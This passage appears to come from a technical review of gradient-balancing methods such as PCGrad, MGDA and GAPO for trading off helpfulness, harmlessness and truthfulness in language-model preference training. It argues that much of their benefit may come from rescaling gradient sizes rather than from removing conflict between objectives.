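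Defenders of the newer methods reply that fixed weights can't reach every trade-off, and Li and colleagues cite Hu and colleagues (2023) on this point. Neither of the 2022 studies trained language models on preferences, and the conflict might be worse there. But the preference experiments haven't tested fixed weights thoroughly. Vári-Kakas and colleagues tried only equal weights, and Li and colleagues tried four settings, none with equal weights. Chen and colleagues tried five settings, and their results are the strongest evidence against fixed weighting so far.

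### Removing conflict or balancing sizes?

When two gradients are orthogonal, there is no conflict to remove. PCGrad then gives the plain sum, while MGDA gives helpfulness the weight

$$\frac{\|g_{\text{harm}}\|^2}{\|g_{\text{help}}\|^2 + \|g_{\text{harm}}\|^2},$$

which depends only on the lengths. If measured cosines in preference training are usually close to zero, MGDA and GAPO are in practice ways of adjusting the weights according to gradient size. A noisy gradient is also longer, so some of that adjustment reflects the noise in a batch.

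The experiments on helpfulness and harmlessness fit this interpretation. Rescaling accounted for the difference between GAPO and MGDA, and P-GAPO beat ordinary fixed weights at balanced settings by normalising alone. At $p = 2$, GAPO follows PCGrad's direction when the gradients conflict, but its harmlessness score was lower than at $p = 1$, where GAPO only normalises the gradients and adds them. The clipping test on RACO also suggests that more correction isn't always better. Limiting the correction improved results most at weights of 0.8 and 0.2, where Chen and colleagues expected the most severe conflict.

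Balancing gradient sizes doesn't explain all the results, however. On Gemma, normalised MGDA did worse than equal weights. Projection removes particular directions without equalising the objectives, so its benefits are better evidence that opposition itself matters. When Sun and colleagues protected only the truthfulness direction during DPO on Qwen, SimpleQA accuracy was 3.17%, compared with 1.94% when they protected only helpfulness and 1.57% with no protection. The ability whose gradient they protected recovered most. They don't report how much of each safety gradient the projection removed, or what happens when it removes an unrelated direction of the same size.
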